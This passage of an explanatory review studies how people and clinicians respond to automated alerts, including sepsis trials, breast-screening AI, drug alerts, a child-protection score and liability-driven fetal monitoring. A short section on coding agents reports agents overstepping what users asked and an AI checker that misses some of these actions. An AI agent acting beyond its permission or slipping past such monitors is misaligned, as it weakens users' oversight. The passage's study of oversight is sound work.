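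Three of the nine programmers with those highlights fixed the zero and submitted the program without the missing piece, but so did three of the ten with highlights on improbable code and two of the eleven with no highlights. The omission was easy to miss in any version, and the tests gave everyone false reassurance. Those who missed it with the edit-based highlights finished sooner than those who missed it without highlights (6.84 minutes against 7.53), but these groups had only three and two people.

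Several programmers said in interviews that they took the absence of highlights as a sign that the code was correct, but their edits don't clearly show this. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that programmers changed about 13% of the tokens outside the edit-based highlights, and about the same share of those same tokens when nothing was highlighted. The highlights seem to have drawn more attention to the marked code without greatly reducing attention to the rest.

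The experiment with hedges doesn't show false reassurance either. If people had taken an unhedged answer as safe, they should have accepted more of the wrong ones than people whose AI never hedged. On questions the AI got wrong without hedging, people were right 43.6% of the time in the first-person group and 32.8% in the impersonal group, compared with 33.0% for people who saw no hedges.

The strongest sign of reduced checking comes from the diagram of reasoning steps. People who saw it followed links and searched the web less often than people who saw no flags. They still searched more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, but they apparently treated the diagram as a partial substitute for checking. One explained that the tool had already summarised "all key information". Every step in the diagram had a score, so people were relying on the display as a whole rather than on the absence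 of a flag.

None of these experiments gave people much time to learn to rely on the absence of a warning. Skitka's students often missed events that their aid failed to announce, but they had reason to relax because the aid was usually right. That doesn't apply to people who answer eight questions with an AI that is wrong on half of them. The older experiments are probably a better guide to the risk of missing what a system fails to flag when someone uses a mostly reliable system every day.

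### Handing the doubtful cases to a person

When an AI system abstains from answering, nobody has to decide how far to trust a doubtful answer. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover" and distinguish it from detecting errors in the system's output. They point out that the person taking over needs to know enough about the situation to do so safely.

In the example above, the system was right on 80 of the 200 answers it labelled "40% confident". If a person answers those questions instead and gets 60% of them right, the total rises from 800 correct answers in 1,000 to 840. If the person gets only 35% right, it falls to 790. The system's confidence ratings are equally well calibrated in both cases. In the income experiment, handing the low-confidence cases to people would not have improved accuracy, because people were less accurate than the program on those too.

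A system can also offer some help when it hands over a case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items for which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items where the AI's answer was right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. The first gain is of little use, since accepting the AI's answer would have been right every time on those items. Handover can improve on the AI's answer only where that answer is wrong, and there the hints made no clear difference. When people instead worked on parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers, the gain was not concentrated on the items the AI got right.

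Experts are most likely to do better than an AI on cases where it is uncertain, but most of these experiments used online workers answering questions outside their field. Even the professional programmers worked on short exercises, without the project knowledge they would have in their jobs. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study by Tschandl and colleagues in which AI assistance improved diagnostic accuracy more when it included confidence scores. That supports the view that flags help people who can apply their own knowledge, though it doesn't show that this knowledge was why the scores helped.

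## AI alerts in everyday use

People who receive alerts at work have other patients or cases waiting, and their response can affect someone else. The best evidence on how they respond comes from hospitals, because some have randomly assigned patients or wards to visible or hidden alerts. The evidence from child protection and software agents comes from before-and-after comparisons and usage logs, which show what overseers did but seldom whether they were right.

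### Sepsis alerts in randomised trials

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and it is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. Early treatment can save lives, but early signs such as fast breathing have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts the staff.

Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested such an alert on 45 wards in five hospitals, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Their trial, SCREEN, took place in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. The software used a rule rather than AI. It raised an alert if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. All the wards began with hidden alerts, then switched to visible ones in a random order,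 five wards at a time. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, specifies that the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and that the bedside nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it.

The results below come from Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials in intensive care. The middle five rows cover only patients who set off an alert.

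| | Visible alerts | Hidden alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who set off an alert | 14.6% | 17.6% |
| Nurse acknowledged the alert | 73.4% | 12.2% |
| Lactate blood test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| Blood cultures during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| Death in hospital within 90 days (all patients) | 3.2% | 3.1% |

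Staff acknowledged most of the visible alerts, but only about one in seven alerted patients had a lactate test, a standard early check for sepsis, within 12 hours. Treatment increased, and the share of patients given fluids doubled. But fewer patients set off an alert on the wards with visible alerts, so the two groups of alerted patients may have differed.

The raw death rates were almost identical, but after adjustment for ward and date, patients on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die (risk ratio 0.85, 0.77–0.93). The date matters because the visible alerts came later, when the pandemic had begun. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the visible group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% in the hidden group, and this difference could have masked a real benefit in the raw rates. The adjusted result is convincing only if the statistical model accounted for the pandemic correctly.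 If it did, the alerts prevented one death for every 206 patients screened, or one for about every 30 patients who had an alert.

Some results also suggested over-intervention. After adjustment, patients on the wards with visible alerts had higher odds of starting dialysis (odds ratio 1.20) and of catching *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. But they had lower odds of acquiring drug-resistant bacteria (0.88), and heavier antibiotic use should raise those odds. The harms are plausible, but the same doubts about adjustment apply to them.

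Smaller trials have also changed treatment more clearly than outcomes. In *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025), four children's emergency departments used a machine-learning model that seldom raised an alert. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested paging clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing part of the recommended treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial in which the software also notified a pharmacist. In a 2026 trial reported by Clinical Trials Arena, an AI tool reviewed patients' records and gave doctors feedback on whether they had met the American quality standard for sepsis care.

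| Trial | Patients | Treatment, with and without the signal | Outcome, with and without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's emergency departments | 1,331 | Antibiotics and fluids within an hour: 39.0% and 38.9% | No clear difference in shock |
| Pages about incomplete treatment | 1,377 | Full treatment given: 22.7% and 17.1% | Deaths: 8.4% and 8.3% |
| Alert that also went to a pharmacist | 598 | Median time to antibiotics: 2.3 and 3.0 hours | Days alive and out of hospital, of 28: 24.1 and 22.5 |
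| AI review of records | 301 | Standard met: 82.9% and 70.1% | No significant difference in deaths or intensive care |

The pages led to full treatment for one more patient in every 18. They didn't noticeably increase needless treatment, since about 69% of patients in each group had no bacteria in any culture, and doctors stopped antibiotics early about equally often in both. There was no sign of fewer deaths, but a trial of this size could easily miss a modest reduction.

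*The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven randomised studies of 3,409 patients with sepsis, all published before SCREEN. The odds ratio for death was 0.84, similar to SCREEN's adjusted result, but its interval (0.60–1.18) included a moderate increase in the odds of death. Patients in the alert groups received antibiotics an average of five minutes sooner, which probably explains little of any reduction in deaths.

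### Two generations of software in breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to reading supported by AI. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the highest-scoring images.

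Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*, report that screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group. The latest results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026), cover cancers found between screening rounds. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65–1.18). AI support was no worse than standard double reading by this measure, and may have been better.

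Early computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious areas of the image, did much worse in everyday use. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) compared readings made with and without CAD at 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD.

| | Fenton, without CAD | Fenton, with CAD | MASAI, without AI | MASAI, with AI |
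|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screenings | 4.15 | 4.20 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women recalled per cancer detected | 24 | 31 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With computer-aided detection (CAD), radiologists recalled about 30 more healthy women per 1,000 and biopsies rose by about a fifth, but the number of cancers detected hardly changed. Radiologists over-intervened in response to the software's marks, much as doctors performed extra caesareans in the fetal monitor trials, though an unnecessary recall or biopsy does less harm than an unnecessary caesarean.

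MASAI's software was far newer than CAD, but it was also used differently. CAD marked images that a radiologist was already reading, whereas MASAI's software also produced a score that determined which women got a second reader. The radiologists differed too, since the Swedish ones recalled few women even without AI. We can't tell from the comparison how much each of these differences affected the results. It is too early to know whether MASAI's extra detections will reduce deaths, and some of those cancers might never have caused harm.

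### How many sepsis alerts staff receive

Epic, whose record systems many American hospitals use, released its own sepsis model in 2018. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model raised alerts in 6,971 of 38,455 hospital stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%).

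According to these figures, about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis, and staff had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients who did. Only 183 of the patients with an alert had sepsis that staff had not treated in time, so the alert could have improved care for about one in 38.

Timing was another problem. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of two county emergency departments in 2023, reports a median warning time of zero minutes, so about half the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that the model had learned to detect doctors' suspicions, because its performance dropped sharply when researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. An alert based on a doctor's own orders can add little to what she already knows, much as INFANT's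 alerts often repeated what the midwife had already seen on the tracing.

According to the same article, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The pandemic may have made the model less accurate, but the article notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

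Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found that it outperformed the old version in all four. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of alerted patients had sepsis at some point in their stay.

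The same model looks much worse if an alert counts as right only when sepsis follows soon. Staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within 12 hours of the alert, and 24 to 69 for each that began within four. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found a similar gap at another hospital, where the positive predictive value was 14.5% per patient but only 4% per prediction (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026). The per-patient figure is appropriate for deciding whom to put on a watch list, but the per-prediction figure is a better guide for a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now.

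Wong and colleagues calculate that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but wouldn't make the remaining ones much more accurate. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a nurse who changed hospitals would have to relearn what a score meant. The study did not examine whether the new version saves lives, although 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

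### Fast responses and fewer deaths

The most cited success for a sepsis alert is the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) covered 590,736 patients monitored at five hospitals. Its analysis included 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had identified before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when no clinician did.

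All of these patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow or absent ones. Staff may confirm an alert quickly when the signs are obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could improve a patient's chances in ways the adjustment didn't account for. The result is consistent with alerts helping when somebody acts on them, but it doesn't show how many deaths the system prevented.

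Other hospitals have changed what happens after an alert. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically calls the rapid response team, which treats patients who suddenly get worse on ordinary wards. Call-outs rose and deaths fell, but patients were not assigned at random, and other changes in care could have contributed.

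A study by Gallo and colleagues gives stronger evidence. When a patient's score on Epic's deterioration index crossed a cut-off, the system alerted a nurse and a doctor to meet briefly about that patient. The researchers compared patients just above the cut-off with those just below it, who should have been almost equally ill. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, reports that the share of patients whose care had to be escalated was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the cut-off. This estimate applies only to patients near the cut-off, and it measures the combined effect of the alert and the meeting.

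### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions between drugs, and doses that may be too high. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts.

A high override rate can result from poor alerts or from doctors dismissing useful ones. Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*. Doctors overrode 53% of the alerts, and reviewers judged about half of a sample of these overrides appropriate. If the sample was representative, doctors wrongly dismissed about one alert in four.

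The averages did not show how much the types of alert differed. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that monitored only override rates would judge the two types equally poor, and miss that it needed to remove most of the allergy alerts but get doctors to follow most of the kidney ones.

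Making an alert harder to dismiss can also do harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial of an alert that all but blocked doctors from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that can make it cause bleeding. Doctors abandoned the order 57% of the time with the alert and 14% without it, a large gain in compliance, the usual measure of an alert's success. But the alert also delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the researchers ended the trial early.

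### Child-protection staff and a faulty risk score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible neglect or abuse. Since August 2016 a program has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child being removed from home is high enough, the program labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

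*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared decisions before and after the score was introduced, using 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017. Staff investigated about 45% of reports in both periods, probably because the agency was already investigating as many cases as it could. But with the score, they investigated more of the cases that met the program's criteria for mandatory investigation (71%, up from 58%) and fewer low-risk and moderate-risk cases.

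Because of a technical fault, some of the program's inputs were wrong, often because the database returned a zero in place of the correct value. Staff therefore sometimes saw a different score from the one the program should have produced. The researchers later recalculated the scores and checked whether decisions had followed the scores staff saw or the recalculated ones.

The decisions matched the corrected scores better than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. Staff were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have been labelled mandatory whatever score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

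Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. For most displayed scores, overestimates made no clear difference to their decisions. They resisted false reassurance better than false alarms, the reverse of what Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event.

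Staff were well placed to check the score because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which usually contained the correct information the program had missed. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. Most of the errors were small. Staff also saw the score without an explanation, and an explanation might have discouraged them from looking further.

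The corrected score is only an estimate of a child's risk, so a decision that agrees with it could still be wrong. The share of investigations that led to no services for the family fell from 63% to 56% after the program began, which provides some independent support for the decisions. But another official decides whether a family receives services, so the drop doesn't show whether children were safer.

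### Permission requests from software agents

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before doing anything that could cause damage. These requests are weak alerts because they usually mean that the type of action is risky, such as deleting files, not that anything seems wrong with the specific action.

Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. A careful user would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, so the high rate is not necessarily a sign of inattention, though it is often taken as one. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a better measure, but calculating it requires someone to identify the harmful ones.

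In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for around 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

Experienced users therefore seem to stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in. This could be better oversight, since they decide when to intervene based on what they see, but it works only for actions they notice in time and can undo. The figures also compare different people at different levels of experience, and those who continue for 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

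Anthropic responded by reducing permission requests. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can work freely but can't reach other files or websites. In the company's own use, the sandbox cut requests by 84%. The later "auto mode" has another AI model check each action and block any that appear dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for.

In Anthropic's tests, this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. If one action in 1,000 overstepped, then out of 10,000 actions the checker would catch about 8 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly block about 40 good ones. Only about one block in six would be right, but that is still far better than asking the user about every risky-looking command. The remaining danger is that users will stop looking for the actions the checker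 misses.

### Why the responses differ

The number of alerts explains some of the dismissals. Michigan's nurses complained about volume, and the laboratory experiments on alarm fatigue suggest that people would respond more slowly to alerts as inaccurate as Epic's. But treatment didn't change in the children's emergency departments either, even though alerts there were few and staff described them as valuable and unobtrusive. Fewer alerts can save staff time and keep them willing to look, but to change treatment, an alert also has to provide information they would otherwise have missed.

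The effort and staff time an action takes are a better explanation for over-intervention. In SCREEN, alerts doubled the use of fluids, which a nurse can start quickly, but had no clear effect on transfers to intensive care or calls to the rapid response team. INFANT's alerts similarly led to a few more scalp blood tests but hardly any more caesareans. Recalling a woman for another mammogram takes the radiologist little effort, and the burden falls mostly on the woman. In Allegheny County, by contrast, each investigation used up scarce staff time, and the score changed which families staff investigated without increasing the total number of investigations.

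Users also have a reason to approve an agent's requests, because rejecting one halts work they wanted done, while approving it takes one keystroke. Strom's alert instead made it laborious to continue, and doctors then gave up some prescriptions their patients needed.

A second check helps if it draws on different information. Hotline staff could compare the score with the call and the family's records, and a doctor who overrides an allergy alert may know that the patient has taken the drug safely before. Different information isn't essential, since MASAI's second reader looked at the same mammogram as the first, but that reader was used only for the women the AI rated most likely to have cancer. None of these studies varied only the second check, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of better software or more experienced staff.

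The results also look better when an alert goes to someone whose job is to act on it, such as a pharmacist or a rapid response team. But most of that evidence is non-randomised, and in the pharmacist trial the emergency staff also received a flag. A trial listed as Veeva's *sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients* tests this directly. It randomly assigns 25,668 patients to have an alert sent to the nurse, the prescribing clinician, both or neither.

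## How fear of liability shapes the use of monitors and AI

Staff who respond to an alert may also consider how their response would look in court. If nobody acts on a warning and the baby is injured, a lawyer can use the record of the warning to blame whoever ignored it. A needless caesarean usually ends with a healthy baby, and nobody can prove that the baby would have been just as healthy without it. Reliance on a signal is liability-driven when staff use or obey it because of how the record would look, not because it helps the decision.

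### How a private penalty lowers the action threshold

The basic action threshold, H ÷ (H + B), counts only the harm and benefit to the patient. Suppose the overseer also expects a private penalty, L, if she ignores an alert that turns out to be true. L covers damages, time in court, distress and loss of reputation, all weighted by how likely they are. Acting on a true alert now gains B for the patient and spares the overseer L, so she will act when

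p × (B + L) > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H ÷ (H + B + L).

In the running example, where B is 50 times H, the patient's threshold is 2.0%, so an alert that is right 1.8% of the time doesn't justify intervening. If L is also 50 times H, the overseer's own threshold falls to 1/101, or 1.0%, and she intervenes, which leaves her patients worse off overall. Even a penalty just above about 5.4 times H, roughly a tenth of the benefit at stake, is enough to change her decision.

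A larger penalty can make even a weak uncertainty flag seem worth acting on. If L were 250 times H, her threshold would be 0.33%, and she would intervene on a flag that raised the probability of a problem only from 0.2% to 0.4%. She would make about 250 needless interventions for each needed one.

The distortion arises because the overseer is penalized only for misses. If she also faced a penalty M for each needless intervention, her threshold would be (H + M) ÷ (H + M + B + L). This equals the patient's threshold when M ÷ L = H ÷ B. In the example, the distortion would disappear if the penalty for a needless operation were one-fiftieth of the penalty for a miss.

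Some fear of blame can also improve decisions. If answering an alert means getting out of bed at three in the morning, a doctor may require a higher probability of trouble before responding than her patient would. A penalty for ignoring true alerts moves her threshold closer to the patient's, which is one of the usual arguments for holding doctors liable.

### The tracing as protection and as evidence

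*Perpetuating Myths, Fables, and Fairy Tales* (Sartwelle, Johnston and Arda, 2015) makes the strongest version of the claim that lawsuits explain fetal monitoring, arguing that hospitals use the monitor almost solely to defend themselves against lawsuits over cerebral palsy. Thomas Sartwelle is a defence lawyer in Houston, and the article is openly polemical, but its account of how the monitor changed the evidence in court is plausible.

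When doctors checked the fetal heartbeat by ear, the only record was what they wrote down, and lawyers could hardly shake a doctor's recollection in court that it had sounded normal. The electronic monitor produced a graph of the whole labour, which expert witnesses could search years later for the moment when a caesarean would have saved the child. According to Sartwelle and colleagues, lawsuits multiplied, and doctors responded by watching the tracing more anxiously and operating whenever it looked doubtful. They blame this for much of the rise in American caesareans to 33% of births in 2013, although monitoring raised the caesarean rate far too little in the randomised trials to account for that.

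Their account also implies that a doctor who fears lawsuits might be safer without a tracing, if the tracing gives claimants their best evidence. In a law article on the monitor's risks, Lent argues that listening is at least as safe for the baby and more likely to protect the doctor from liability.

Legal custom may explain why few doctors take this advice. De Vries and colleagues report from their earlier research that when the best evidence conflicts with common practice, courts usually side with common practice. Doctors who defend themselves by saying they followed their professional association's guidelines rather than the local standard of care often lose. A doctor who gives up the monitor while her colleagues keep it therefore takes a legal risk that she wouldn't take if they all gave it up. So fear of lawsuits could keep the monitor in use even if monitoring has increased the total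 number of lawsuits.

Lawyers for injured children see the same record differently. Jacob D. Fuchsberg Law Firm's *Fetal Monitoring Errors* (2026) describes staff who misread or ignore warning signs on the tracing, causing brain damage or death. The firm makes money from such cases, as Sartwelle's side does from defending them, but the complaint is sometimes justified. INFANT's expert panel thought better care would probably have changed the outcome for 27 of the 71 babies it reviewed, and without a tracing, parents in that position might be unable to show what went wrong. But an expert who knows a baby was injured tends to read the tracing more harshly, so the record can also make reasonable care look negligent.

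### What staff say about lawsuits

De Vries and colleagues spent 121 hours in 2018 and 2019 observing a labour ward at a large American teaching hospital, and formally interviewed six people with influence over its practice. The ward's policy supported intermittent listening for healthy women, but staff put most of them on the monitor on admission. Staff called fear of litigation "the elephant in the room". De Vries and colleagues also quote a common saying among obstetricians that the only caesarean you get sued for is the one you don't do.

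But the obstetricians they spoke to didn't think lawsuits were the main reason for monitoring. One said her colleagues' chief aim was to keep the baby from harm. Another, who had looked after a mother whose baby died after intermittent monitoring, felt she could help a woman recover from an unwanted caesarean but never from losing a baby.

In the formula, this obstetrician is describing a very large B, not a large L. The two appear only as a sum, so a doctor who dreads losing a baby and one who dreads being sued for it will operate at the same threshold. We therefore can't infer their motives from their decisions, and the doctors themselves may not know them.

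Not everyone on the ward believed that the tracing protects them, though a doctor can doubt that it would help her and still be afraid to be without it. One obstetrician pointed out that experts disagree about what tracings show, and another that almost anyone can find a way to interpret a good tracing badly.

Chuey, De Vries and colleagues (2020), in *Maternity Providers' Perspectives on Barriers to Utilization of Intermittent Fetal Monitoring*, held seven focus groups with 41 nurses, midwives and doctors. All the groups knew the evidence in favour of listening intermittently for low-risk women, so ignorance of the research doesn't explain why they rarely did it. Fear of liability was one of seven themes. Another was "deflection of responsibility", where people said somebody else had insisted on the monitor. Interviews in general therefore need to be read with caution, because citing a fear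 of lawyers is also a convenient way to blame an outsider for a habit.

The same fear appears outside the United States. *Professionals' views of fetal monitoring during labour* (Smith, Begley and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 11 studies of 1,194 midwives, nurses and doctors, mostly in Britain, Ireland and the United States. Many valued the tracing as "proof" that the baby had been well in their care. One midwife said that when staff only listen to the heartbeat, "it's your word against theirs". Norwegian midwives were among those who saw this proof as protection against criticism and lawsuits, although Norway compensates injured patients without requiring them to show fault.

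MacLellan, Ade and colleagues (2026), in *Facilitators and barriers to the practice of intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring*, found similar attitudes in 11 maternity units in England and Wales. One midwife described her and her colleagues' practice as "defensive" and mentioned having "the backup of that trace". Midwives attributed this defensiveness partly to press coverage of public inquiries into maternity care, and those in units with poor inspection ratings described a heavy burden of audits. The National Health Service, not the individual midwife, normally pays the damages when parents sue. So L seems to consist largely of blame, and a reform that only reduced payouts might not lower L much.

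Journalists have reached similar conclusions. Sarah Kliff investigated the monitor for the New York Times in November 2025, and according to WHYY's *Investigating the high rates of C-sections*, she attributes its continued use to fear of lawsuits as well as business and efficiency reasons. Frasch and colleagues put more weight on the courts, arguing that doctors terrified of enormous verdicts respond to ambiguous Category II tracings with unnecessary caesareans. The interviews show that the fear is real and widespread, but they can't show how many operations it causes.

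### What happens to caesareans when the law changes

Economists have tried to measure this by comparing doctors who face different legal risks. The US military provides an unusually clean comparison. Active-duty patients can't sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but family members treated there can, and so can anyone treated at a civilian hospital.

Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, used this difference to study childbirth. They compared births to the same mother under different rules, and also used the closure of base hospitals, which forced families to go elsewhere. They found suggestive evidence that immunity led to more caesareans and more intensive treatment, without measurable harm to patients. If fear of lawsuits drove caesareans, immunity should have made them rarer.

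By contrast, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), their study of hospital care in general, found that immunity reduced spending by about 5%, again with no measurable harm. Doctors do seem to practise defensively, but in childbirth this doesn't necessarily mean operating more.

One explanation is that patients can also sue over operations, since a caesarean can cause serious bleeding or damage other organs. Immunity therefore removes the penalty M for operating as well as the penalty L for waiting. If M matters more to doctors than the interviews suggest, removing both could lead to more surgery. *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability laws?* cites a similar pattern among older Americans with shoulder problems, who had more surgery in states where doctors faced less legal risk.

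Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod also found mixed effects in *First Do No Harm?* (2008), a study of American births from 1989 to 2001. Caesareans became more common in states that capped damages for pain and suffering, but less common in states that limited the rule that one defendant can be made to pay for harm that others also caused. Currie and MacLeod think the second reform makes doctors more careful because it ties what they pay more closely to their own fault. The caps reduce the cost of any mistake, including performing an unnecessary operation.

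Other evidence fits the usual view better. Yuda (2018), in *Public and social environment changes and caesarean section delivery choice in Japan*, followed Japanese hospitals and clinics from 1999 to 2014 and found that caesareans rose with the number of malpractice lawsuits. They also rose with the lump sum that families receive for a birth, so money seems to have mattered too. Lawsuits and caesareans might both have risen because patients and doctors were becoming less willing to accept risk.

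#### Compensation without fault

Virginia and Florida have schemes that compensate families for certain severe birth injuries without a finding of negligence. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* (Cardoso, Zarin and colleagues, 2017) describes a study of 571 Virginia obstetricians, some of whom had joined the state's scheme. After adjustment, participants had a caesarean rate only 0.8% lower than the others, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The exact size is doubtful because the confidence interval printed in the review, −0.23 to 0.01, doesn't contain the estimate. Doctors also chose whether to join, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

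These schemes are also narrow. Virginia's received 30 claims in nine years and Florida's 196 in eight, and doctors in both states could still be sued over everything else. In interviews for *Providers' perspectives on the vaginal birth after cesarean guidelines in Florida*, an obstetrician said her colleagues lived in "constant" fear of being sued. Another said that nobody would sympathise with a doctor after an unusual pattern on the monitor. Because the schemes left this fear in place, they are a poor test of what would happen without it.

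New Zealand, Sweden and Japan have national schemes that compensate patients for some injuries without proof of negligence. New Zealanders have been unable to sue for damages over most medical injuries since the 1970s, yet about three in ten births there are by caesarean, not far below the American rate. Sweden's rate has long been much lower, at around one in six. Japan introduced its scheme for cerebral palsy in 2009, though parents can still sue, and Yuda describes the caesarean rate as still rising steadily years later. Countries differ in too many ways for these comparisons to isolate the effect of law, but New Zealand shows that a country can have a high caesarean rate without a high risk of lawsuits.

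Liability reforms can reduce lawsuits. Cardoso and colleagues report that claims against obstetricians and gynaecologists covered by one Mississippi insurer fell from 60 a year to about 15 after the state capped damages for pain and suffering. But a fall in claims doesn't show that doctors changed how they treat patients. If the burden of liability consists mostly of dread and lost reputation, doctors may remain as cautious as before, especially if they don't know how much the risk has fallen.

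### Staffing, habit, pay and convenience

The monitor also saves work. A midwife who listens has to go to the bedside every 15 minutes, whereas central screens let one nurse watch several women at once. Smith and colleagues cite surveys in which 72% of English midwives and 54% of nurses in Michigan said that staff were more likely to choose the monitor when they were short-staffed. They also point out a flaw in the legal reasoning. A midwife who attaches the monitor because she can't be in the room may not be watching the tracing either, so it could record a problem that nobody noticed.

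Convenience encourages the use of monitors in other ways too. On the ward that De Vries and colleagues observed, nearly 40 doctors shared the care of low-risk women with about 200 nurses. An obstetrician explained that relying on a nurse's report of the heartbeat takes trust, which is hard to build with that many people. A tracing lets her check the heartbeat herself. Nurses can also scroll back through it to fill in notes they had no time to write.

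Habit then makes listening harder to bring back. One obstetrician on the ward had never learned to do it in training, and a medical student who had been there for five weeks didn't know what it was. MacLellan and colleagues found listening almost absent from the obstetric units they visited, and junior midwives had few chances to practise. By this stage the fear of being sued hardly matters, because staff who can't listen confidently will prefer the monitor anyway.

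Simple changes can reduce some of these obstacles. The American ward's computer system used to order continuous monitoring for every woman on admission. A committee of midwives, nurses and doctors changed the default to intermittent monitoring, and clinicians then had to enter a risk factor to order continuous monitoring. Intermittent monitoring increased among suitable women, although the law had not changed. Two of the British units always had a senior midwife on shift to support junior colleagues, and women there reliably received intermittent monitoring.

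#### Hospitals that reduced caesareans

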